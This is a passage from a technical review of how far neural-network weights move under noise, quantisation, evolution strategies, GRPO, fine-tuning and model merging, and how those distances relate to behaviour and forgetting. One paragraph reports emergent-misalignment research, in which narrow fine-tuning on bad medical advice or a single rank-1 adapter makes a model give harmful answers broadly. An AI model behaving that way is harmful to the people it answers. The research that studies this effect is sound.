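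They then left the weights alone and gave each copy a fixed random preference for some tokens over others by adding random numbers to its output scores. On a set of harder mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for weight noise with the same number of copies. A vote among random samples of the original model's answers reached 77.7 percent. In a larger comparison with 5,000 copies per method, weight noise and score noise were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did better on three of the other six.

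The gains therefore don't require specialist models nearby in weight space. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out such models, however, and the largest language model they tested has 7 billion weights, well below the largest model in *Neural Thickets*.

### Super weights

Changing a single weight can ruin a language model's predictions. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama-7B to zero, and its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.11 to 35.14 percent. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead lowered average accuracy only to 69.22 percent and raised perplexity to 6.08.

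They call such weights super weights and found between one and six in each model they list. A super weight sits in an early layer and multiplies an already unusually large signal. Skip connections (links that add a layer's input to its output) carry the resulting enormous signal through the rest of the model. Removing the super weight from Llama-7B cuts this signal by 75 percent and makes the model favour common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model assigns "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent. Without the super weight, its top choice is "the", at 9.0 percent.

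The enormous signal explains only part of the super weight's effect on accuracy. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the signal by hand, the model recovered about 42 percent of its lost accuracy.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test with Yu and colleagues' super weights and found a similar collapse in all five models. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. No weight in that model is much larger than 0.83, so removing two moves the model a Euclidean distance of at most about 1.2. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight would move it about 36, but would change a weight of that size by only about 0.1 percent.

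The largest single change ranks these two moves correctly, but it isn't reliable either. Subramanian and colleagues removed two of the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, each about 1.2 in size, and perplexity didn't change. Removing weights chosen the same way had practically no effect in four other models. These five models may still have super weights, because Subramanian and colleagues chose weights by size alone, whereas Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for spikes in the signals.

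The apparent damage also depends on the measure. Removing two super weights from OLMo-7B multiplied its perplexity by about 4,400 but lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. Choosing among four given answers is much easier than writing coherent text.

Sensitive weights are not necessarily good ones to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 100 of the sensitive weights in OLMo-1B, accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.65 to 25.30 percent, about the same as guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy to 64.18 percent, although they ran this comparison only once.

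### Why quantisation looks at outputs

The obvious way to quantise a model, rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value, minimises the weight error but not always the output error. In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, every input is (t, t). Suppose both weights are 0.4, so the correct output is 0.8t, and both have to become whole numbers.

| Rounded weights | Euclidean weight error | Output | Output error |
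|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), both to the nearest | 0.57 | 0 | 0.8t |
| (1, 0), one rounded up | 0.72 | t | 0.2t |

Rounding one weight away from its nearest value increases the weight error but cuts the output error to a quarter, because the errors in the two weights partly cancel. Lu and Ni's random rounding worked for a similar reason, since it kept the errors in one matrix from adding up in the same direction.

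For a whole layer, let E be the matrix of rounding errors and C the average of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs. The average squared output error is then

trace(E C Eᵀ).

This equals the squared Euclidean weight error if C is the identity matrix, which requires the inputs to be uncorrelated and equally large, but real inputs are neither. GPTQ, a widely used method from 2022, estimates C from sample text and rounds the weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the remaining weights to cancel as much of the output error as it can.

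C is one of the two matrices that KFAC stores for each layer. The other describes how the model's final output responds to that layer, and minimising the layer's output error ignores it. The method can therefore prioritise reducing errors in outputs that later layers hardly use, but it can process one layer at a time without calculating gradients through the whole model.

The formula also explains why a few weights need extra precision, since an error in a weight matters in proportion to the signal the weight multiplies. According to *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025), Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that protecting 1 percent of the weights could greatly reduce quantisation error. They identify the important weights by the size of the incoming signals. In *Cherry on Top*, Cui and Wang (2024) also keep a small set of influential weights in high precision and round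 the rest.

Large weights also cause a problem by widening the range that the allowed values have to cover. Suppose a block of weights lies between −0.05 and 0.05 except for one weight of 0.8. With 4 bits there are 16 allowed values, and spreading them evenly from −0.05 to 0.8 puts them 0.057 apart. Every other weight in the block then rounds to one of only three values. Without the large weight, the allowed values would be 0.0067 apart.

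Yu and colleagues set the super weight aside, clip the other outliers to a narrower range, round everything, and then put the super weight back. This lets simple rounding work on much larger blocks of weights. Clipping can move the other outliers a long way, but even removing 7,000 of them lowered Llama-7B's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

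## Fine-tuned language models: distance moved and behaviour changed

Unlike random noise, fine-tuning moves a model's weights in a direction that improves its scores on a task, but two methods can reach similar scores after moving the weights very different distances. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, separately with evolution strategies (ES), which uses no gradients, and with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does. The resulting models were about equally accurate, but ES had moved the weights roughly a hundred times as far as GRPO.

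### Evolution strategies and GRPO

ES works by trial and error on the weights. At each step it makes N copies of the model, adds different random noise to each, and scores every copy on the same problems. It converts the scores to z-scores, which give the number of standard deviations each score lies above or below the average. The model then moves by

Δw = α · (Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N) / N,

where Zᵢ is the z-score of copy i, εᵢ is that copy's noise (scaled to a standard deviation of 1 in every weight) and α sets the step size. The model therefore moves towards the noise of copies that did well and away from the noise of copies that did badly. Hoy and colleagues used 30 copies, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015, and α = 0.00075.

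GRPO varies the answers instead of the weights. Here the model writes eight answers to each problem, and each answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if not. A gradient step then makes the answers that score above the average for that problem more likely and the others less likely. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the problem has no effect on the step.

The four tasks were Countdown, mathematics problems, multiple-choice chemistry questions, and yes-or-no questions about a passage of text. Each had only 200 training problems.

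| Task | Original model | ES, 100 steps | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 72.4% | 68.8% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 68.1% | 74.9% |
| Reading | 83.7% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

With 300 steps, ES had the highest accuracy on all four tasks and used about 11 times as much computation as GRPO. With 100 steps, it used 3.7 times as much.

### The random-walk law

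Hoy and colleagues explain the distance by looking at weights that don't affect the score. The noise in such a weight is unrelated to the z-scores, so each product Zᵢεᵢ is as likely to be positive as negative. The z-scores have an average square of 1, so the sum of the N products has a variance of N. Multiplying the sum by α/N gives the weight's movement in one step, which has a variance of α²/N. The steps are independent, so their variances add up to α²T/N after T steps. For d such weights, the expected squared distance is

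α² T d / N.

With α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4 billion and N = 30, the squared distance is 7,500, so the distance is about 86.6. When Hoy and colleagues trained one model on the four tasks in turn, for 100 steps each, its distance from the original weights matched the formula at every stage.

| Trained so far | Predicted ES distance | Measured ES distance | Measured GRPO distance |
|---|---|---|---|
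| Countdown | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| + mathematics | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| + chemistry | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| + reading | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The ratio between the two methods ranges from 87 to 107. The formula has no adjustable constants and assumes that no weight matters, so nearly all the distance ES covers is drift. The drift doesn't slow down when there is nothing left to learn, because z-scores scale even tiny differences between copies to the same range.

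A distance of 87 spread over 4 billion weights means that each weight moved by only about 0.0014 on average. The gap between the methods is smaller in spectral distance, which limits how much a layer's output can change. Hoy and colleagues report that the stable rank of the updates (the squared Euclidean size of a matrix divided by its squared spectral size) averaged 1,100 for ES and 60 for GRPO after the first task. Dividing each Euclidean distance by the square root of the stable rank reduces the gap from 87 times to about 20 times after the first task, and from 94 times to about 29 times after all four. These figures are rough because they apply an average stable rank to the whole model.

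### Two solutions at right angles

The two updates point in almost unrelated directions. After the first task, the cosine of the angle between them was 0.0001, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Two random directions in a space this large typically have a cosine of about 0.000016, so the updates do have a little in common.

Hoy and colleagues also mixed the final weights of the two models in proportions of 25, 50 and 75 percent. The mixtures did about as well as the two models or better, so there was no barrier between the solutions, which would have shown up as a drop in accuracy. They argue that both methods reach the same solution along the few directions that matter for the tasks, and that ES also drifts far along flat directions, where mixing doesn't cause errors.

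The measured angle doesn't fit this explanation well. If the ES update were GRPO's update plus unrelated drift, ES would have moved a distance of 1 in GRPO's direction, and the cosine would be 1/87, or about 0.011. The measured value is a hundred times smaller, so ES moved less than 0.01 in that direction. Hoy and colleagues get a prediction of the right size by assuming that about 100 directions matter, but that calculation doesn't use the actual lengths of the updates. It seems more likely that many directions improve the score, as the experiments with random subspaces also suggested, or that much of GRPO's update is unnecessary.

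The paper's model of a single ES step supports the second possibility. When the score depends linearly on the weights, the average movement towards better scores is at most α per step, however large the gradient. Over 100 steps that adds up to at most 0.075, less than a tenth of the distance GRPO moved. On this account, a useful movement of at most 0.075, accompanied by a drift of 87, raised Countdown accuracy by 55 percentage points.

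### Why fresh noise does more damage

A model can move this far during training and improve, but noise of the same length often makes a trained model worse. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* tested this on a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, which moves such a model a distance of about 84, left the original model's average score on Countdown and Sudoku roughly unchanged, although individual copies varied. After 100 steps of training, the same noise clearly lowered the average. After 500 steps, the noisy copies' Sudoku scores were several standard deviations below the trained model's. The original model was poor at these puzzles, so its scores had less room to fall. This also helps explain why the large models in *Neural Thickets* could tolerate so much noise.

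ES kept improving the model even at stages when all 30 noisy copies scored worse than the model they came from. The bad copies still contain information about which directions are less bad, and averaging reduces the damage from curvature far more than it reduces the useful movement along the gradient. With the settings used, the noise in each copy is 2√30, or about 11, times as long as the averaged step. Under the quadratic rule, the damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the step does about 1/120 as much damage as a copy's noise. The noise in a typical copy moves it 0.001 along the gradient, either uphill or downhill, while the averaged step moves the model at most 0.0005 and, on average, uphill.

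The drift that builds up over many steps also differs from fresh noise of the same length. Fresh noise is spread evenly over all directions, stiff or flat. During ES training, a wrong move along a stiff direction lowers the score, and later steps tend to undo it. In Hoy and colleagues' quadratic model, if each step removes a tenth of the displacement along a stiff direction, the drift there levels off at the size that about five random steps would produce. Drift along a flat direction keeps growing, and after 100 steps it is more than four times as large as the drift along the stiff one.

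Some weights behaved this way in a 500-step run on Llama-3.2-3B. Many of the weights that rescale signals inside the network reached 90 percent of their final distance by about step 130, while the large matrices drifted throughout. The rescaling weights are so few that they hardly affect the total distance. The close match between that total and the random-walk law is therefore weak evidence of whether training limited movement along the stiff directions.

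### Flat for one task, stiff for another

ES corrects only the errors that lower the score on the current task. Moving the parameters in a direction that has little effect on the Countdown score can still have a large effect on performance on chemistry questions, and nothing stops the model from drifting in that direction.

After training on Countdown, the KL divergence between the new and old models on Countdown problems had a median over three runs of 0.20 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO. On chemistry questions, which neither model had trained on, the divergence was 0.14 for ES and 0.01 for GRPO. Subsequent training on mathematics shifted the chemistry predictions by a further 0.31 with ES and 0.01 with GRPO. The runs varied widely, and one of the three ES runs had a shift of 1.28.

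The ES model also lost some general knowledge. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent over the four tasks, while the GRPO model gained 0.8 points. On an instruction-following test, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3, so drift didn't damage everything. Accuracy on earlier tasks also fell in some runs. In a single run on Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4 to 20.3 percent while ES trained the model on the other three tasks, but rose slightly with GRPO.

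Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss when training on a single task in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. With ES, Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10 percent below its best value, whereas HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO.

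The random-walk law may explain the continued decline: between step 200 and step 500, drift grows by another 58 percent, although the useful movement has largely ended. Abdi and colleagues attribute the decline to the size of the ES update, which is about a thousand times that of GRPO, and to its changing nearly every weight. Their comparison can't separate these two causes, since ES differs from GRPO in both.

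### What predicts forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. They first compared reinforcement learning (training on scores, here with GRPO) with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities.

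Training language models repeatedly takes a lot of compute, so the search for a predictor used the small digit network described earlier. To classify a handwritten digit as even or odd, the network had to output any digit of the same parity, so "8" was a correct answer for a picture of a 4. The task therefore had many perfect solutions. The table shows how well a quadratic curve in each measure fitted the loss of accuracy on the clothing pictures.

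| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to fine-tuned | 96% |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to original | 93% |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 80% |
| Weight change weighted by Fisher information | 58% |
| Spectral size of the weight change | 58% |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 56% |
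| Euclidean change in internal signals | 55% |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 34% |

The output measures in this table use inputs from the new task, so they are practical when the old data are unavailable. In the language models, the same kind of curve in KL divergence explained 71 percent of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy.

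Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions with a low KL divergence because it learns from the model's own answers. Suppose "4" and "8" both count as correct for an image of a 4, and the original network gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 on odd digits, which are wrong. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 0.75 and 0.25, and the KL divergence from new to original is log(1/0.8) = 0.22. Supervised training on labels that are always "8" gives "8" a probability of 1, which is also always correct, but the KL divergence is log(1/0.2) = 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong scores converges to the correct solution with the lowest KL divergence in this direction.

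A more direct test used supervised training on labels calculated to give perfect accuracy with the least KL divergence. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so the advantage comes from the solution rather than the training method.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The Fisher-weighted distance in the table is the idea behind elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. EWC takes the quadratic rule for KL divergence, with only the diagonal of F computed on the old task's data, and adds the result to the loss on the new task:

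new loss + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ is that weight's diagonal entry, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is a squared Euclidean distance in which each weight's squared change is multiplied by its Fᵢ. Suppose λ is 1 and the new loss, with a curvature of 1, would on its own move a weight to a new value. With the penalty, the weight moves only a fraction 1/(1 + Fᵢ) of the way there, which is about 1 percent if Fᵢ is 100 and almost the whole way if Fᵢ is 0.0001.

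EWC's penalty doesn't account for flat directions that involve several weights at once. In the model with two equal features, both diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix are 1, so with λ = 1 the penalty is half the squared Euclidean distance. The penalty is 25 for the move (5, −5), which changes no predictions on the data, and only 0.01 for the move (0.1, 0.1), which changes them all. With the full Fisher matrix, the penalties would be 0 and 0.02.

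In Shenfeld and colleagues' test, the Fisher-weighted distance also used inputs from the old task, but it did no better than spectral distance. One likely reason is that the quadratic rule is reliable only for short moves, and these networks had moved far enough to learn a new task.

### Evidence for and against KL divergence

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, found that forgetting rose with KL divergence from the original model across supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and their own method. Their method saves ten checkpoints from a first training run, then trains a new model on a mixture of the checkpoints' answers and the reference answers. In a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy on school science questions from 66.9 to 42.3 percent. Accuracy was 65.4 percent after training on the mixture and 66.7 percent after GRPO, a reinforcement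 learning method.

Khan and colleagues also proved a limit on forgetting. If a test gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, the average score can change by at most the average of √(2·KL). A KL divergence of 0.005 on every question limits the change to 10 percentage points. But this limit uses the KL divergence on the test's questions, so it doesn't explain why KL divergence on the new task should predict forgetting elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism for that either.

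The results for ES suggest that a smaller KL divergence on the new task doesn't always mean less forgetting. ES changed the predictions on Countdown less than GRPO did, but changed those on chemistry more. On the reading task, the median KL divergence was 0.10 for ES and 0.24 for GRPO, yet MMLU accuracy fell by 0.8 points with ES and rose by 0.3 with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues' finding that ES forgets more on Countdown supports this only indirectly, because they compare weight changes and not KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues compared only gradient methods. A plain gradient step doesn't move along directions that are flat on its training data, so most of what it changes may be visible on the new task, while most ES drift is not.

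*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* reports mixed correlations for gradient methods, ranging from −0.55 to 0.54, after fine-tuning on invented news stories and on biomedical documents. Each was calculated from so few models that none is statistically distinguishable from zero, so they neither confirm nor refute the rule.

In a more informative experiment from the same paper, fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on the news lowered its score on hard mathematics problems from 49.9 to 24.5 percent. Adding a KL divergence penalty to the same training reduced the drop by only three points. Low-rank adapters, which restrict the weight changes to a few directions per matrix, kept the score at 43.5 percent, but the model learned less of the news.

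The models lost most in the skills that had improved most between their first training on raw text and their later training as assistants, such as mathematics, programming and following instructions. Across the tests, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was at least 0.83 for three of the four models and 0.56 for the fourth. Fine-tuning seems to push a model back towards how it behaved before it was trained as an assistant. KL divergence measures how much the predictions changed but not in which direction, so it can't distinguish this kind of change from a harmless one of the same size.

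Training is also meant to change some of a model's predictions. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forgetting Is Everywhere* that a change in a model's parameters or beliefs is not in itself forgetting, because new data can justify the change.

### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001, compared with only 6 to 15 percent after supervised fine-tuning. This suggested that models forget less after reinforcement learning because most of their weights barely change.

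Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the unchanged weights to rounding. The models used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.02 and rounding gives 0.02 again. A thousand such steps have no effect if the computer rounds after each one. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with 32-bit numbers, performance was identical and no weights stayed unchanged.

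Rounding doesn't explain why supervised fine-tuning changes so many more weights in the same number format. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the source of the training answers matters more than the method. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91 percent of the weights unchanged, while a preference-training method left only 7 percent unchanged when its data differed from the model's own answers. The two explanations, rounding and the source of the answers, are compatible if training on familiar answers makes small changes and rounding then removes the smallest. In that case, the share of unchanged weights is a crude measure of the size of the changes.

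Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated the training while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new model matched the old one to within 0.0001 in every weight and did at least as well on every test. These results are less surprising if rounding would have kept most of the frozen weights unchanged anyway.

An update that changes few weights can still change a layer in many directions. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the matrices of changes had over 99 percent of the maximum possible rank, so the updates could alter a layer's response to almost any input. Rank counts every direction equally, however small the change along it, so most of those alterations may be tiny. This is why the stable rank of GRPO's updates in Hoy and colleagues' experiment could be as low as 60.

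### One direction, broad effects

Even a rank-1 update, the lowest rank possible, can change a model's behaviour on a wide range of questions. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced this effect by training on bad medical advice, among other datasets, and found that a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it.

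A rank-1 adapter adds a matrix of the form u·vᵀ to one of the model's weight matrices. For an input x, this changes the layer's output by u·(vᵀx), a shift that is always along u and is proportional to the component of x along v. Any prompt that produces an input with a component along v therefore shifts the output along u, whether or not the prompt has anything to do with medicine. In a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an adapter on the matrix that Turner and colleagues chose has about 19,000 trainable parameters.

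An adapter's rank doesn't limit the Euclidean size of its change, because u and v can be any size. But a rank-1 change has the same spectral size as Euclidean size, while ES spreads its update across many directions. The ES update to a typical matrix has a stable rank of 1,100, so its spectral size is only about 3 percent of its Euclidean size. A rank-1 adapter could therefore match the largest effect of the ES update on that layer's output with a change about 33 times smaller in Euclidean size.

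## Separately trained models: far apart in weights, similar on the data

Models trained from different random starts end up with almost unrelated weights, unlike fine-tuned versions of one model, which all start from the same weights. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained the same image classifiers several times from different random starts and found that their weight vectors were nearly at right angles to each other. If two such vectors have the same length, the distance between them is about 1.4 times that length.

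The classifiers reached similar accuracy but made different mistakes. A ResNet-20 classified 90 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so two networks with that accuracy could disagree on at most 20 percent of the images. If they made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on at least 18 percent. Fort and colleagues found that networks trained from different starting weights disagreed much more often than checkpoints (saved versions) from a single run. They also changed a trained network's weights, for example with random steps, to try to vary its predictions. At the same accuracy, the altered networks' predictions varied less than those of networks trained from different starting weights, especially on harder datasets.

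### Straight lines and curved paths

Researchers often compare two trained models, A and B, by mixing their weights:

w(λ) = (1 − λ)·w_A + λ·w_B,

where λ runs from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the mixture's loss exceeds the corresponding mixture of the two models' own losses:

barrier = max over λ of [ loss(w(λ)) − (1 − λ)·loss(w_A) − λ·loss(w_B) ].

Two models with almost no barrier between them are linearly mode connected.

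Even two networks that compute the same function can have a loss barrier between them. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. One hidden unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the other has −1 for both. Swapping the units moves the weights a distance of 4 but leaves the function unchanged. Halfway between the two networks, every weight is zero, so the output is always zero. If the correct output is x, the average of x² is 1, and the loss is half the squared error, then the barrier is 0.5.

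Even when there is a barrier on the straight line between two trained networks, a curved path of low loss can connect them. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) credits Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues with first observing such paths. For example, in the earlier model v·tanh(w·x), the weights (w, v) = (1, 0.657) and (3, 0.502) both give the correct output of 0.5 at x = 1, but their midpoint gives 0.56. The curve of perfect fits connects them with no error at x = 1.

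Predictions on other inputs can still change along such a path, as they do in this model at x = 0.1. Fort and colleagues report that predictions also change substantially along low-loss paths between real networks, so a path with constant loss can connect quite different functions.

### Matching the hidden units

Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change the function it computes, so part of the distance between two networks may come from the arbitrary order of their units. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that if two networks are wide enough, reordering the units of one can almost eliminate the barrier, which is the rise in loss along the straight line between their weights.

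In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) developed three algorithms for finding such a reordering. One, weight matching, looks for the order that minimises the Euclidean distance between the networks. It pairs units with similar incoming and outgoing weights, one layer at a time, and repeats the process because reordering one layer affects the best order for its neighbours. They used this approach to find the first zero-barrier connection between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. They also constructed a counterexample to the idea that all solutions lie in a single low-loss region after reordering.

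The networks had to be very wide. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) recount in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that matching didn't reduce the barrier enough for ResNet-20 until the network was 32 times its usual width.

Permutation matching only slightly reduces the distance between two networks' weights, even when almost no loss barrier remains between them. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024) measured both the distance and the barrier, and used the slope and curvature of the loss at the two networks to predict the barrier.

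| Network and data | Distance before matching | Distance after matching | Predicted barrier after matching | Measured barrier after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 800 | 746 | 2.96 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 711 | 661 | 7.52 | 0.17 |
| Fully connected, clothing pictures | 122 | 100 | 0.93 | −0.18 |
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 81 | 65 | 0.04 | −0.03 |

The distance fell by 7 percent for the first two networks and by 18 to 20 percent for the others. If curvature stayed the same, a 7 percent shorter distance would lower a quadratic barrier by only about 14 percent. The large errors in the predicted barriers also show that the networks were still too far apart for the quadratic rule to be accurate.

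Ito and colleagues explain the result by looking at how each layer stretches its inputs. Networks trained from different starting points stretched their inputs by almost the same amounts, but in different directions. Matching mainly lines up the directions that each layer stretches most, which have the largest effect on its output. The many weaker directions stay misaligned, so the distance between the networks' weights remains large.

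Each pair of networks may also need its own reordering. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that earlier experiments did not show that one reordering of a network could connect it to all the others at once. However, a single reordering did align two networks at every stage of their training.

### A low barrier doesn't mean the same function

Very wide networks may not need matching. When Ito, Yamada and colleagues averaged the weights of two ResNet-20s at 32 times the usual width without matching them, accuracy was 2.7 percentage points below that of the original networks. With matching, the drop was 5.1 points. Averaging makes the network's predictions much less confident, so the researchers had to rescale its scores to make the loss barrier small.

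To see why, suppose each network's signals have almost no effect when they pass through the other network's weights. The averaged network then carries both sets of signals side by side, and halves each of them at every layer. After L layers, its scores are

(scores of A + scores of B) / 2^L.

With ten layers, the sum is divided by 1,024. The division doesn't change which class scores highest, so the averaged network makes the same choices as an ensemble that adds the two networks' scores. It can therefore be accurate even if A and B disagree on many inputs. Ito and colleagues found that the averaged network's scores came close to this pattern as width increased, but the effect disappeared when they weakened weight decay.

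*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) also found that the barrier after matching falls as networks get wider, even though the matched units don't become more alike. The barrier therefore seems to fall because mixing their weights does less harm in wide networks.

In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) moved wide ResNet-20s a tenth of the way towards matched trained partners, which raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Random steps of the same length made almost no difference, and random steps as long as the full distance to the partner changed accuracy only slightly. On a path five times that long, accuracy held steady for a short stretch and then fell sharply.

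### Matching transformers

Reordering is often not enough for transformers, which have many other symmetries. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) also rotated the signals that pass between layers and adjusted the surrounding weights to compensate. Their learned matching starts from weight matching, then uses gradient descent to search for the symmetries that give mixtures of the two models the lowest loss.

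Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the method to larger models. They also adjusted the matrices inside attention and moved both models towards each other. The first two rows of the table are from Theus and colleagues, and the rest are from Li and Shen.

| Model | Barrier without matching | After weight matching | After learned matching |
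|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | not given | 0.18 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | not given | 1.53 |

Learned matching reduced the barrier for the 1-billion-weight Pythia models by 95 percent, from 4.60, which multiplies perplexity by about 100, to 0.23, which multiplies it by about 1.26. For OLMo it removed 81 percent of the barrier, but perplexity was still more than four times as high at the worst point as at the ends.

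The low barriers probably overstate how well the models fit together. Li and Shen tuned the matching on text from WikiText and measured the barrier on other WikiText text. Some mixtures did better than both original models. With 10 percent of one 1-billion-weight Pythia model and 90 percent of the other, perplexity was 13.0, compared with about 17.7 for each model alone. The matching doesn't change the original models' predictions, so the mixtures probably did better because the matching fitted them to WikiText.

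The merged models did much worse on other tests. On a set of science questions, the original 1-billion-weight model answered 83.9 percent correctly, the merged model 64.4 percent and a plain average of the weights 35.5 percent. The two Pythia models in each pair had trained on different versions of the same text collection, one with duplicates removed, so the differences between them don't all come from their random starts.

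Smaller experiments give similar results. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), reordering lowered the barrier between two small transformers from 1.68 to 0.66, and also allowing sign flips lowered it to 0.42. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports linear connections between mixture-of-experts models after matching their sub-networks.

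### Runs that share a beginning

Two runs often need no unit matching if they share the early part of their training. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues copied a partly trained network and trained each copy on the data in a different random order. If they made the copies after a short early period of training, there was almost no barrier on the straight line between the copies' final weights. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes a shared early trajectory and unit matching as the two usual ways to get a linear connection.

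Early training is extremely sensitive to small changes in the weights. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of ResNet-20s on the same data in the same order, differing only by a small change to one network's weights. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier between the final networks. The same changes had much less effect when made only 0.5 percent of the way through training. After the halfway point, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the network's initial weights to produce any barrier.

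Reordering the units didn't lower these barriers. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the runs probably learned different functions, although a better matching algorithm might still find a connection.

Weight distance and barriers were closely related in the small image classifiers but had little or no correlation in the fine-tuned language models. Longer pretraining (the initial training on general text) didn't always make fine-tuning more stable. For some tasks, the BERT language models with the most pretraining had the largest barriers.

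Starting from the same pretrained weights doesn't guarantee similar predictions. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites a 2021 result from Zhong and colleagues on BERT models trained with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices). Changing the fine-tuning seed added more disagreement on the task than changing the pretraining seed.

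### The same path through prediction space

Networks that are far apart in weight space can still learn in much the same way. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* compared networks by their predictions, so it could include different architectures. The experiment used 2,296 training configurations on CIFAR-10, covering fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks with different sizes, optimisers, training settings and random starts. Saving each network at about 70 points during training gave 151,407 models.

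For each image, the comparison used the Bhattacharyya distance between two models' probabilities p and q,

−log Σ √(p(c)·q(c)),

averaged over the images. It is zero if the models give identical probabilities. A model that gives all ten classes equal probability is 1.15 from the correct labels.

Predictions on the 50,000 training images can vary in 450,000 dimensions, but three dimensions captured 76 percent of the structure of the distances between models, and 50 captured 98 percent. On test images, they captured 63 and 95 percent, respectively. In a smaller experiment with 792 models on ImageNet, a larger image collection, three dimensions captured nearly 84 percent.

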